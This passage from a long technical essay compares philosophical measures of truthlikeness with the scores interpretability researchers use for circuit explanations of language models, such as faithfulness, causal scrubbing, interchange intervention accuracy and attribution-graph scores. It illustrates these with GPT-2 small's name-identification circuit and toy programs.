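All of these disagreements arise even when everyone agrees on the distances between possibilities. Knowing how far each possibility is from the truth doesn't determine how far a claim is from the truth when it allows several possibilities. Philosophers call this the extension problem. Schurz and Weingartner consider it the main defect of the likeness approach, because there is "apparently no objective way to decide" among the many rules.

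Oddie's reply was to look for principles that would narrow the choice to one rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the three that he proposed in 2013:

- Uniform distance: if every possibility an explanation allows has the same distance from the truth, the explanation has that distance too.
- Pareto: if we replace one allowed possibility with another that is at least as close, the explanation doesn't get further away.
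- Difference: the effect of such a replacement depends on nothing except the distances of the two possibilities and the number of possibilities the explanation allows.

Averaging satisfies all three, and Oddie proved that no other rule does, except weighted averages if some possibilities count more than others. The min–sum average violates uniform distance because it gives "exactly one of the three claims is wrong" a score of 2, even though every possibility that statement allows has one error. The min–max average violates the difference principle because replacing a possibility with two errors by one with a single error changes the score if the old possibility was the worst one allowed, but otherwise may not.

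This shows what each side has to give up, but it doesn't settle the argument. Someone who thinks vagueness should count against an explanation will reject uniform distance in exactly the cases where it rules out the min–sum average.

In 2007 Sjoerd Zwart and Maarten Franssen argued that no single measure could satisfy both Popper, who wanted stronger truths to count as closer to the truth, and those who want similarity to count. They adapted Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions, and concluded that any apparent compromise between content and likeness favors one side.

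The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that their definitions of the content and likeness approaches are too narrow, since the first excludes Popper's own definition and the second excludes Tichý's averaging. Under looser definitions, the min–sum average belongs to both approaches. Niiniluoto (2003), in *Content and likeness definitions of truthlikeness*, accepts that his theory can produce either kind of ordering.

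Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, found that the compromise fails if we accept his three principles and also require stronger truths to always be closer to the truth. No falsehood can then be closer to the truth than the empty statement.

We can see why with a finite number of possibilities. The three principles require a statement's distance from the truth to be the average distance of the possibilities it allows. If we start with the empty statement, which allows everything, and rule out one non-actual possibility, we get a stronger truth, so the average must fall. Removing a number from a list lowers the average only if that number was above average, so every non-actual possibility must be further from the truth than the empty statement is. A false explanation allows only non-actual possibilities, so it must be further away too.

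In the running example, the possibilities with one error don't meet this condition, because their distance is 1 and the empty statement's is 1.5. The condition holds if all non-actual possibilities are equally far from the truth. Averaging then brings back both of Popper's bad results, and no falsehood is closer to the truth than any other.

We have to give something up, and Popper's principle looks like the least harmful loss when grading explanations of a network. Averaging satisfies it for plain lists of claims, and the exceptions all involve a truth joined to a falsehood by "or". A measure that treated every false explanation as worthless would be useless, since nearly all the explanations we want to grade are partly false.

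### Laws and mechanisms

*d*, *s* and *m* are three facts about GPT-2 small, but a mechanism also determines what the network would do if its input or the activity of some head were different. In this respect, a mechanism is more like a law of nature than a list of facts, and philosophers have a separate term, legisimilitude, for a claim's closeness to a true law.

*Approaching probabilistic laws* (Niiniluoto, 2021) starts with laws about which combinations of properties are possible. Suppose we describe prompts by whether a name repeats and whether the suppressing heads are active, which gives four combinations. Suppose the true law is that the heads are active exactly when a name repeats, so two combinations are possible and two are not. The claim that the heads are always active is wrong about two of the four, so its distance from the truth is 1/2. The claim that they are always active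 when a name repeats, and may or may not be active otherwise, is wrong about one, so its distance is 1/4.

Other laws describe how one state leads to the next, which is closer to what a circuit does. With four possible states, there are sixteen possible transitions, and Niiniluoto again counts the disagreements. Two deterministic laws that differ only about where one state leads disagree on two transitions, since each includes one that the other excludes, so their distance is 2/16. In its simplest form, this measure counts every wrong transition equally, no matter how closely the resulting state resembles the right one.

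Laws that relate quantities need another kind of distance. Niiniluoto compares the values that two functions *f* and *g* give for each input *x*, using the Minkowski metric:

distance = (∫ |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)|ᵖ d*x*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this adds up the gaps between the functions. When *p* is 2, large gaps count for more, and as *p* goes to infinity only the largest gap matters.

The choice of *p* can change which law is closer. Recall the test in which "John" appeared twice and "Mary" appeared once, twice or three times. We can treat the circuit as a law that predicts the model's logit difference from the number of times "Mary" appears, and compare it with an invented law whose predictions are always exactly 1 too low:

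| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Circuit | Invented law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.23 |

With three inputs, we add the gaps instead of integrating. When *p* is 1, the circuit is slightly closer to the model, at 2.90 against 3.00. The invented law is closer when *p* is 2, at 1.73 against 2.06, and when only the largest gap counts, at 1.00 against 1.94.

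The invented law also has the right shape. The model's preference for "Mary" falls each time the name appears again, and it falls by the same amounts under the invented law, whereas the circuit's preference falls and then rises. A Minkowski distance doesn't take shape into account, as Niiniluoto acknowledges in a footnote, because it compares the values of two functions, not their mathematical form.

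García Lapeña (2021), in *Truthlikeness for deterministic and probabilistic laws*, argues that this makes it inadequate as a measure of truthlikeness. A law can be accurate and still be wrong about how a system behaves. He adds a second factor, nomicity, which he measures by comparing the derivatives (rates of change) of the two functions. For the three prompts, we can instead compare the changes from one row to the next. The invented law matches them perfectly, while the circuit is off by 0.96 and then 1.34.

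This seems right for mechanisms. Anyone predicting the effect of another repetition needs the direction of the change, and the circuit gets the direction of the last change wrong. But the proposal has to balance accuracy against shape, so it has a version of the problem that Kuipers found in the min–sum average. The two factors are different kinds of quantity, and changing their relative weights can change which explanation ranks first.

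Language models assign probabilities to outputs, so explanations of them may need a measure suited to probabilistic laws. For these laws, Niiniluoto uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) over all outcomes, where *p*ᵢ are the true probabilities and *q*ᵢ are those the proposed law gives. García Lapeña also considers it the best available measure of accuracy for such laws, though he again adds a factor for behaviour.

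Divergence can heavily penalize a simple explanation. On the ordinary prompts, a logit difference of 3.48 gives "Mary" about 97% of the probability that the two names share. The strike-out procedure, taken literally, gives "Mary" 100%. It is off by only three percentage points, but its divergence from the model is infinite because it gives zero probability to the other name, which the model gives about 3%.

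The divergence is also asymmetric, so swapping the model and the procedure in the formula gives a different result, about 0.04 bits. For laws that rule out some outcomes, Niiniluoto uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two and is always finite. By that measure, the procedure is about 0.015 bits from the model.

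## How do interpretability researchers score an explanation now?

Measures like Oddie's average start from a known truth and count the errors in a claim. Nobody has a list of the true claims about a real network, so researchers score explanations by experiment. They replace some of the network's activity in a way that should be harmless if the explanation is right, then check how much changes. Four kinds of score are in use:

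| Score | What the experimenter replaces | What the experimenter compares | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit faithfulness | Everything outside the circuit | The model's preference for the right answer, before and after | 1 |
| Loss recovered | All activity that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right | The average loss, before and after | 100% |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | The activity that stands for one variable | The outputs of the network and of a simple model of it | 100% |
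| Replacement-model scores | The MLP layers, with a trained imitation | The influence of readable features and of the imitation's errors | 1 |

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how strongly the model still prefers the right answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this formula:

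faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) ÷ (*m*(network) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the logit difference, and "nothing" means the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right answer equals the full network's.

Suppose the logit for "Mary" is higher than the logit for the alternative by 4 in the full network, by 3 in the circuit alone, and by 1 in the fully ablated network. The circuit's faithfulness is (3 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1), or about 0.67. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline when they calculated the 87% they reported. Their method would give this circuit 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

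The baseline can also be negative. If the experimenter replaces all the activity with activity from a sentence whose right answer is "John", the network will give "John" a higher logit than the other name, perhaps by 4. The same circuit then scores 7 ÷ 8, or about 0.88, and a circuit that gives both names equal logits scores 0.5.

A faithful circuit can do the task, but the intact model may not depend on it, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out. So researchers also ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. If the preference for "Mary" falls from 4 logits to 1.3, the formula gives (1.3 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1), or 0.1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls this number "completeness", and a perfect circuit scores 0. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports the size of the drop instead, which is 0.9 here, so higher is better.

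Keeping only the chosen components can give a different result from removing them. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts language models to languages with little training data, compares several ways of choosing attention heads. The heads chosen by one method had the highest faithfulness for several languages when the researchers zeroed all the others, but removing those heads did much less damage than removing the main circuit. The paper suggests that the other heads were redundant or had been interfering.

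Wang and colleagues tested completeness more strictly by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still performed similarly. If the circuit lacks some of the model's backup heads, its performance should drop more than the model's.

The whole network is perfectly faithful and complete, so researchers also want circuits to be small. Wang and colleagues called this minimality and checked that each head in the circuit made a difference in at least one setting. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the share of the model's connections that a circuit includes. It also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size. Every circuit beat all 100, though this is an easy test to pass.

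The same paper measures faithfulness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, so lower is better and a perfect score is 0. Readers can't assume that "faithfulness" scores from two papers are comparable, or even that higher is better in both.

### How the ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices an experimenter makes when ablating part of a model. These include whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace their activity with, and whether to ablate at every token or only at certain positions. The paper compares seven earlier studies, and no two made the same six choices.

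They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit. Its original score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with their averages, except at the positions where the circuit uses them. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. Resampling instead of averaging lowered it, as did ablating at every position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

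Ablating connections at specific positions best matches the original hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit that way. The median score with this method was well over 100%, which means the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. That isn't a good match to the model, although a reader might take it for a better result than 87%.

Wang and colleagues calculated each average from about seven sentences per template, but Miller and colleagues also found that the score keeps rising as the number of sentences grows. In a forum post, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, they report that about four sentences are enough to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that averaging over so few sentences pushes the model towards particular wrong names instead of just removing information.

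The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the model's. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 4 logits on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3 and 2. If we average first, the circuit recovers 100% of the model's preference. If we divide first, we get 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Some prompts gave scores in the tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the model's own preference is close to zero. Scores for the middle half of the prompts could still span as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

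Researchers who make different choices here are sometimes asking different questions about the network. Zero ablation replaces a head's activity with zero, which removes all the information it carries, including information that is the same for every prompt, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation replaces the activity with an average over similar prompts, which keeps that shared information. Zero ablation therefore suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that determine that a name comes next, and mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted.

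Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its mechanism was known. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit can omit this connection under resampling, which leaves the position information intact, but needs it under zero ablation, which destroys that information. They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine a single best circuit unless the ablation is also specified.

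This justifies only some of the variation. No one asks a question about GPT-2 small that calls for seven sentences per template instead of a hundred, so a difference that comes from the number of sentences is measurement error. Such error can easily matter because some researchers use a cutoff. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* counts a circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the performance difference. The Mary-and-John circuit is only two points above that cutoff, and Miller and colleagues moved its score by much more than two points.

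### Fixing the ablation or reporting several

Mueller and colleagues responded by standardizing the procedure. Their benchmark pairs every prompt with a counterfactual prompt, and the experimenter replaces activity from the first prompt with activity from the second. They also score a search method on a series of circuits, ranging from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them.

"MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" argues that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, and splits it into two metrics. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It rewards finding the parts of the model that help with the task. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so a perfect score is 0. It rewards behaving like the model, including where the model does badly.

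The two goals can lead to very different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for one search method on the Mary-and-John task in the model Gemma-2 2B. Its CPR is 3.20, so its circuits favored the right name more than three times as strongly as the model did, averaged over circuit sizes. Its CMD is 0.04, which is close to perfect. The two scores must come from different circuits, because circuits with a CPR of 3.20 would have a CMD of at least 2.20. Of the two scores, only CMD could measure closeness to the model's real computation.

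However, CMD gives most of its weight to large circuits, which researchers find least useful. Circuits with more than 10% of the connections make up 90% of the range of sizes. A method would score about 0.03 if its circuits did nothing until they included 3% of the connections and then matched the model perfectly. *Slaying the Hydra* proposes a score that gives small circuits more weight.

Fixing the ablation makes scores comparable, but they still depend on it. On the name task in GPT-2 small, one search method gets a CMD of 0.03 when it searches with counterfactual prompts and 0.29 when it searches with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference, because searching with counterfactual prompts is more like the test.

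*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) instead reports several scores side by side. The software measures faithfulness with counterfactual activity and, separately, with zero or mean ablation. It gives no score if the baseline's performance is too close to the full model's, because dividing by such a small gap would produce a meaningless number. It also checks whether a search on fresh data finds the same circuit, whether the circuit still works when the prompts are reworded, whether it outperforms random circuits, and whether it works on a related task.

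This hides less than a single number does, but a user still can't tell which of two circuits is better when each scores higher on some of the checks. Researchers still have no common standard. Barez, Wu and colleagues argued for one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, and proposed a framework with five dimensions.

### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests which parts of a network matter. The circuit's heads run normally during the test, so a researcher could be completely wrong about what they do and still get the same score. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a method that also tests what the parts do. The method replaces activity inside the circuit as well as outside it, wherever the explanation implies that the replacement makes no difference.

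Suppose a researcher thinks that the suppressing heads respond only to which name is repeated. The test would go like this:

1. Draw a sentence at random, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary".
2. Give every component that plays no part in the explanation its activity on some other random sentence.
3. For the suppressing heads, draw a second sentence in which "John" is also repeated, such as "After John and Alice had lunch, John handed a book to". If the explanation is right, these heads do the same thing on both sentences.
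4. Rebuild the suppressing heads' activity from their own inputs. Take the detecting heads' activity from a third sentence that repeats "John", and the supposedly irrelevant inputs from random sentences. Continue like this back to the start of the network.
5. See how much probability the network now gives to "Mary". Repeat for many sentences and average the results.

In this case the test should show that the explanation leaves something out. "John" comes second in the opening pair of names in the original sentence but first in the replacement. Mueller and colleagues replicated an experiment showing that the suppressing heads in GPT-2 small carry the repeated name's position as well as its identity. The swap would therefore pass on the wrong position, and the network would do worse.

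The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that this procedure makes the inputs as random as possible while each step in the explanation still receives its usual mix of inputs. It also argues for resampling instead of using zeros or averages. Suppose a model normally relies on module 2, but module 3 takes over whenever module 2 outputs zero. If we replace module 2's output with zeros, the model still does well and module 2 looks irrelevant. If we instead use module 2's output from another input, the model acts on misleading information and does worse, which correctly shows that module 2 matters.

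The experimenter then compares losses. The loss on one input is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so lower is better. The score is

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (random loss − model's loss)

expressed as a percentage. The scrubbed loss is the average from step 5. The random loss is what we get by shuffling the right answers among the model's outputs, so that the two are unrelated. An explanation scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged.

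The appendix warns that this percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and is just an aid for comparing losses. The percentage can be negative or exceed 100%. The baseline is also very poor, because shuffling the answers makes a confident model do worse than one that guesses cautiously without using the input.

The researchers' own work on a tiny transformer shows how much this matters. The transformer decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The main claims in their explanation recovered 88–93% of the loss, and the final, more detailed version recovered 72%. That sounds respectable, but the loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of

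−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

If the transformer's own loss was close to zero, then a loss of 1.22 at 72% loss recovered implies a random loss of about 1.22 ÷ 0.28, or 4.4. The constant guess would therefore recover about 87% of the loss without any explanation of how the transformer works. The main claims scored only a little higher at the low end of their range, and the detailed version scored much lower.

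One defence of the result is that the scrubbed transformer is still very confident, so it receives a heavy penalty whenever resampling leads to a wrong prediction. Rescaling its confidence would probably make it beat the constant guess. That seems plausible, but a reader who saw only "72%" wouldn't know that the result needed defending. Reporting the constant guess's score next to that figure would make this clear.

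Averaging the loss can also hide mistakes on individual inputs. The appendix discusses a model that stores two quantities in one neuron, where they sometimes interfere. Scrubbing moves the resulting errors to other inputs but leaves their average size about the same, so the score barely changes. The researchers accept this because matching every output would require explaining the noise too. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know why a model fails on a particular input.

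### Causal abstraction

A third approach is to write the explanation as a small causal model, with variables that determine one another, and compare it with the network under interventions. The comparison needs an alignment map, which specifies the network states that count as each value of each variable. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input *x* and every intervention *i*,

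translate(network(*x*, *i*)) = small model(translate(*x*), translate(*i*))

We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the small model.

In the running example, let *D* be the name that the detecting heads mark as repeated and *S* be the name that the suppressing heads block. The small model sets *S* equal to *D* and outputs the other name. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", *D* and *S* are both "John" and the output is "Mary".

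Consider a second sentence that is the same except that Mary gives the drink, so *D* is "Mary". If we run the small model on the original sentence but set *D* to its value on the second, *S* changes to "Mary" and the output changes to "John". We can do the same to GPT-2 small by running it on the original sentence and replacing the detecting heads' activity with their activity on the second. If GPT-2 small then ranks "John" above "Mary", its result matches the small model's. Someone who denies *s* would expect it to still rank "Mary" higher, so this experiment distinguishes the two explanations.

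Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the small model give the same output.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a very small network to show that correct outputs aren't enough. It receives two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and computes "*p* and *q*" using two intermediate numbers:

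*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. One possible explanation is that *h*₁ stores *p* and *h*₂ stores *q*. To test this, we run the network with *p* false and *q* true, so *h*₂ is 0.94, but replace *h*₁ with 0.60, its value from a run where both inputs are true. If the explanation is right, the network should now treat both inputs as true and answer "true". But the sum is 1.54, so it answers "false".

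Only this one of the sixteen pairings of an original input with a source for *h*₁ fails, so the IIA for that variable is 15/16, or about 94%. But if we rotate the two numbers by 20 degrees before swapping, each rotated number equals one of the inputs exactly, and every swap works. The network does store *p* and *q* separately, so the explanation needed a different alignment map. Deciding how much freedom a researcher should have in choosing the map is harder, because it concerns the vocabulary of the explanation.

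A low IIA therefore has at least two possible causes. Mueller and colleagues tested whether models carry a one when they add two-digit numbers. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1. If we replace it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, a model that works this way should answer 32 instead of 42. The best alignment reached an IIA of only 65% in Llama-3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma-2 2B, which is about chance. The models may not use a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that the maps couldn't express.

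An explanation with perfect IIA can also leave out part of what the model represents. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "dog" and "animal". They got 100% IIA for a variable representing whether the first word implies the second. They then found that the model had stored the two words side by side without representing the relation between them.

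*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to describe circuit analysis and causal scrubbing in the same framework. This makes the methods easier to compare, but each still requires a choice of interventions. Mueller and colleagues, for example, leave out every prompt that the model gets wrong, so their IIA gives no evidence about how the model makes mistakes.

### Average error and worst-case error

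Few explanations of real networks are exact abstractions, so researchers measure how far each one is from exact. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) defines the error for one intervention as the distance between the result of intervening then translating and the result of translating then intervening. If the distance is 0 when the results match and 1 when they don't, the average error is one minus the IIA.

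Other distances give partial credit. For the Mary-and-John task, Mueller and colleagues predict the size of the logit difference after each swap. Their best alignment for the identity of the repeated name has a mean squared error of 2.08, or a typical error of about 1.4 logits. That is large, because the model's usual logit difference is only about 3.5.

To get a single score, researchers must also combine the errors from different interventions. Felekis and colleagues note that most earlier work takes the average, while some takes the largest error. For the small "*p* and *q*" network without the rotation, the average error is 1/16 and the largest is 1, the highest possible. The choice can reverse a ranking, because an explanation that is slightly wrong everywhere can have a higher average error but a lower largest error than one that fails completely in a single case and is exactly right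 in the rest. The choice of *p* in the Minkowski distance raises the same problem.

An average over interventions depends on their mix, so a researcher can improve it by including many easy swaps. Easy swaps don't improve the worst case, but nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so a researcher can report only the worst case found so far.

Felekis and colleagues combine worst-case and average scoring. They take the worst case over conditions similar to those in the data, which protects against the data being slightly unrepresentative. But they average over interventions, which they say they do to keep the computation practical. A rare intervention on which the explanation fails badly can therefore have little effect on the score.

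### Scores for replacement models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds and scores its replacement models. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then replace the MLP layers with it and leave the attention heads unchanged.

The simplest score is how often the replacement model and the original model have the same most likely next token. For an 18-layer test model, the best transcoder matched on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy prompts, the researchers used only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

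The imitation's output differs from the real model's half the time, so it isn't a reliable guide to any particular prompt, and researchers correct it for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head attends to each token. The corrected model then reproduces every activation and output on that prompt exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features explain anything, because the researchers added whatever was missing.

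The corrections appear as "error nodes" in an attribution graph, which shows how the words in the prompt influence the features, how the features influence one another, and how they produce the output. Error nodes have no inputs, so the explanation stops wherever the graph reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much the graph depends on them:

- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that we can trace back to the prompt through features alone.
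- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes, with more weight for those that influence the output more.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a "say Mary" feature and 20% from error nodes. The feature gets half of its input from the words in the prompt and half from error nodes. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, because it counts only paths with no error nodes. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.8), or about 0.67, because it also counts steps that are partly explained. This score is unrelated to the circuit score also called "completeness", which comes from ablating the circuit.

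Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. With their usual settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes, though hundreds can remain, and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

If both scores were 1, the error nodes would have no influence, but the replacement model could still reach its output by different steps from the original. The graph also doesn't show why heads attend to particular tokens. For example, when the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt has supplied the "N", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affects where the heads attend, which their method doesn't explain.

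To test whether the original model takes the same steps as the corrected replacement model, the researchers strengthen or weaken a feature in the original and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. The researchers call the degree of agreement "mechanistic faithfulness". They compare the corrected replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

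## Do the best scores go to explanations with the right mechanism?

To check whether explanations with the right mechanism score best, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. Some write a small program and treat it as the network, some build a network around a chosen procedure, and others use a closely studied published circuit. In these tests, most scores fall when an explanation is badly wrong. But on each kind of score, some explanation with the wrong mechanism has still scored high.

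### Errors that cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* applies causal scrubbing to small hand-written programs. One program takes four random digits and adds the first two, then the third, then the fourth. The researchers tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the program could add the digits. Every order gives the same total, so comparing totals can't distinguish the hypotheses.

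Causal scrubbing can tell most of them apart. Suppose a hypothesis wrongly has the first step adding the first and third digits. The experimenter may then replace that step's result with its result on any other array where those two digits have the same sum. The second digit is usually different in the new array, so the total comes out wrong. The average squared error was 0 for the true order and 68.2 when the researchers shuffled the answers. Between these values, it rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, because the program adds them together anyway.

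Another program is supposed to say whether exactly one of two bits is 1, but it just returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. To test this, the experimenter keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, so the program now outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time on every input:

| Input | Right answer | Program's output | Program's loss | Average loss after scrubbing |
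|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes the program worse on 00 and 10 and better on 01 and 11. These changes cancel, so the average loss stays at 0.5, and the article counts this as recovering 100% of the loss. Strictly, the percentage is undefined, because the program does no better than shuffled answers and the formula divides zero by zero. Any hypothesis about which bits matter would pass, including the hypothesis that neither bit matters.

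A third program avoids this difficulty. It adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either −1 or 1, then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter. When the experimenter redraws that entry at random, it stays the same half the time, and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time it changes from 1 to −1, which cancels the error. Another quarter of the time it changes from −1 to 1, and the error is 4. The average is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled answers, so the false hypothesis does recover 100% of the loss. This example depends on averaging absolute errors, since the average squared error would rise from 4 to 6.

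Both of these programs perform badly, so scrubbing can improve some of their answers while making others worse. GPT-2 small gets nearly all the Mary-and-John sentences right, which leaves less room for these effects to cancel out. But someone who wants to know why a model fails will study prompts on which it does badly, where there is more room for cancellation.

One remedy is to compare the scrubbed program's outputs with the original's on each input. In the two-bit example, the outputs differ half the time, which shows that the hypothesis is false. In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a defender of average loss repeats the objection that an explanation shouldn't have to reproduce noise. Another commenter replies that a part of the network that looks like noise on the test prompts may matter a great deal on other prompts. The reply seems right to me for safety work,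 where the test often leaves out the prompts we care about most.

The commenters also consider using the worst swap a hypothesis allows instead of a random one. In the two-bit example, this makes the program wrong on all four inputs. But a worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

Causal scrubbing can also accept an explanation that is true but describes very little of the mechanism. If a researcher claims only that one part of a network sorts a list, the claim passes whichever sorting algorithm the part uses. To test for a particular algorithm, the researcher has to break it into steps and make a claim about each.

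### Preferring the worse of two circuits

Researchers often use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the scores choose well. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would be expected to preserve more of the model's behaviour. For each circuit they measured two quantities, on separate sets of 100 prompts:

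- *F* is faithfulness, measured by how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the model's.
- *Q* is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the model's answer, mistakes included, under resampling.

A score misranks a pair of circuits if *Q* is higher for one and *F* is higher for the other. The researchers used the Mary-and-John task and three others with published circuits. In one, the task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and *Q* is the share of completions that do so. They also used ten small models from the InterpBench benchmark, which supplies the true circuit for each.

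They first altered circuits by replacing some components with the same number of others. When they calculated *F* with resampling, it misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits on the four published tasks. In the InterpBench models, it misranked at most 9.3% of the pairs that included the true circuit. The circuits that *F* wrongly preferred were nearly as good as the true circuit, with an average gap in *Q* of about a third of a percentage point or less.

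The rates were higher when the circuits came from four automated search methods. On the published tasks, *F* misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average gap was still only one or two prompts in a hundred. Because *F* and *Q* come from different prompts, chance could reverse some pairs this close. So these rates are good evidence that faithfulness is unreliable for choosing between nearly equal circuits, but weak evidence that using it often leads to a bad choice.

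Zero ablation did much worse. On the year task, the misranking rate for altered circuits rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than chance, and the average gap was about 26 points. Part of this may come from the difference between two kinds of ablation, since *Q* always uses resampling, so neither result is necessarily wrong.

The InterpBench results are harder to dismiss. In one of those models, *F* under zero ablation misranked 72% of the pairs that included the true circuit, with an average gap of 61 points. The true circuit agrees with the model on 99.9% of answers, so in those pairs the score ranked badly broken circuits above the real mechanism.

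Geng and colleagues think ablation causes these errors by changing the conditions in which the circuit operates, which they call context distortion. The components in a circuit receive signals from components outside it. When the experimenter replaces those signals, the circuit gets inputs it might never receive in the intact model. One circuit may then score higher than another because it is less affected by the unusual inputs.

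To test the idea, they selected 100 pairs that *F* misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the model's own signals on randomly selected connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections. In 96 pairs, some selection made *F* rank the circuit with the higher *Q* first, and the same selection also corrected the ranking on the second set of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

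With fifty attempts, a search could reverse a close ranking by luck, although checking the result on the second set reduces that risk. Restoring a signal may also give a circuit information it couldn't compute itself. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and present the method as a diagnosis, not a new score.

The study's standard for the better circuit, *Q*, is also behavioural. It has some connection with mechanism, because the true circuits in InterpBench agree with their models on 97–100% of answers, and replacing more of a circuit usually lowers *Q*. But in one of those models the true circuit scores 97.8%, and the circuits from each of the four search methods score higher on average, up to 100%. If we went by *Q*, we would prefer the circuits found by search to the one the benchmark's makers specified. The study therefore detects disagreements between two measures of behaviour, and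 a circuit could do well on both and still have the wrong mechanism.

### Testing what an explanation leaves out

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty metrics against a standard that doesn't depend on behaviour. They simulated ten systems for which people already agree on a good explanation, including gas molecules, predators and prey, a gene network, the MOS 6502 microprocessor, and a transformer compiled from a sorting program. For each system, they wrote down the accepted explanation and some deliberately broken versions, then checked which metrics could tell them apart.

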